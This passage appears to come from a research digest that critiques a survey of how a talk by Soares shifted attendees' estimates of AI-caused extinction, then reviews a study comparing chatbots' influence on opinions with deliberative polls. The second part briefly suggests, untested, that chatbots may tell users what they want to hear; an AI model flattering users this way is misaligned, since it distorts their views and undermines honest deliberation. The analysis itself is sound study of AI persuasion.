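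About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same questions before and after. One question asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies proceeded largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which Kestin and Soares report as a rise from 50% to 70%. This exaggerates the change. Of the 89, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 a lower one, and the average rose by only about 6 points. The median rose by 20 points because respondents chose from seven wide ranges.

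| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Went up | Went down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

Kestin and Soares suggest that people updated their beliefs, partly because those who raised their estimates also tended to become more confident. But successful persuasion also makes people more confident. The changes among newcomers fit both explanations, because newcomers had the most to learn but were also the least able to notice what a speaker left out.

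Before the talk, estimates didn't differ much by familiarity with the subject. Afterwards, people who knew less gave higher estimates than people who knew more. This makes it harder to believe that the talk mainly taught newcomers what better-informed people already knew, because one would expect that to bring the two groups' estimates closer together. Still, there were only 10 self-described experts, and they may have been too set in their views to respond to good arguments.

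Kestin and Soares acknowledge that the audience chose to attend and may have felt pressure to report higher estimates, although the survey was anonymous. The event also had no control group. Organisers could separate persuasion from reflection somewhat better by having everyone hear both Soares and an equally skilled critic, and randomly assigning which speaker each person hears first. If both groups ended up agreeing with the speaker they heard first, or both with the one they heard last, the order of the speakers would matter more than their arguments. A second survey a month later would show which changes lasted.

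### Judging chatbots by deliberative polls

Chatbots also change people's opinions, and developers need a way to tell whether that influence is harmful. Hewitt and colleagues propose comparing it with the influence of deliberative polls. If a conversation with a chatbot changes opinions in much the same way as balanced information and discussion with other people do, that is some evidence that its influence is benign. This standard is attractive because people don't have to agree on which opinions are correct, only that deliberation is a fair way to change them.

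Hewitt and colleagues took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. Just over half came from the American part of Meta's 2023 forum, and the rest were about taxes, benefits, climate, energy and elections. They recruited 4,088 Americans through Prolific and had each talk to one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Three quarters of the participants discussed their assigned proposals, and the others talked about travel.

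Conversations about the proposals lasted ten minutes on average. On the proposals about AI, people's answers changed by an average of 1.3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, counting changes in either direction. Across the proposals, average changes in opinion were positively associated with those in the deliberative polls. There was no clear association among people who had talked about travel, so just using a chatbot doesn't seem to explain the result. The six models had very similar effects.

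Deliberation in the polls brought Democrats and Republicans closer together, by about 0.3 points on average, but conversations with chatbots didn't. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that chatbots may tell users what they want to hear more often than other people do, though they didn't test this.

A positive association is also a fairly weak test. Suppose deliberation changes average support for four proposals by −2, −1, +1 and +2 points, and a chatbot changes it by +1, +2, +4 and +5. The changes are perfectly correlated, but the chatbot raises support for two proposals where deliberation lowers it. Developers should therefore also compare the direction and size of the change on each proposal.

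The benchmark also inherits any faults in the original polls. Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge that experts have to choose what goes into a briefing and that no process is free of bias. If a briefing left out an important argument, a chatbot that raised it could look manipulative for informing people better. The polls also go out of date. Those on AI are from 2023, before most people had heard of AI agents. For reasons like these, Hewitt and colleagues advise against training models to reproduce the polls' results and recommend investigating large differences one by one.
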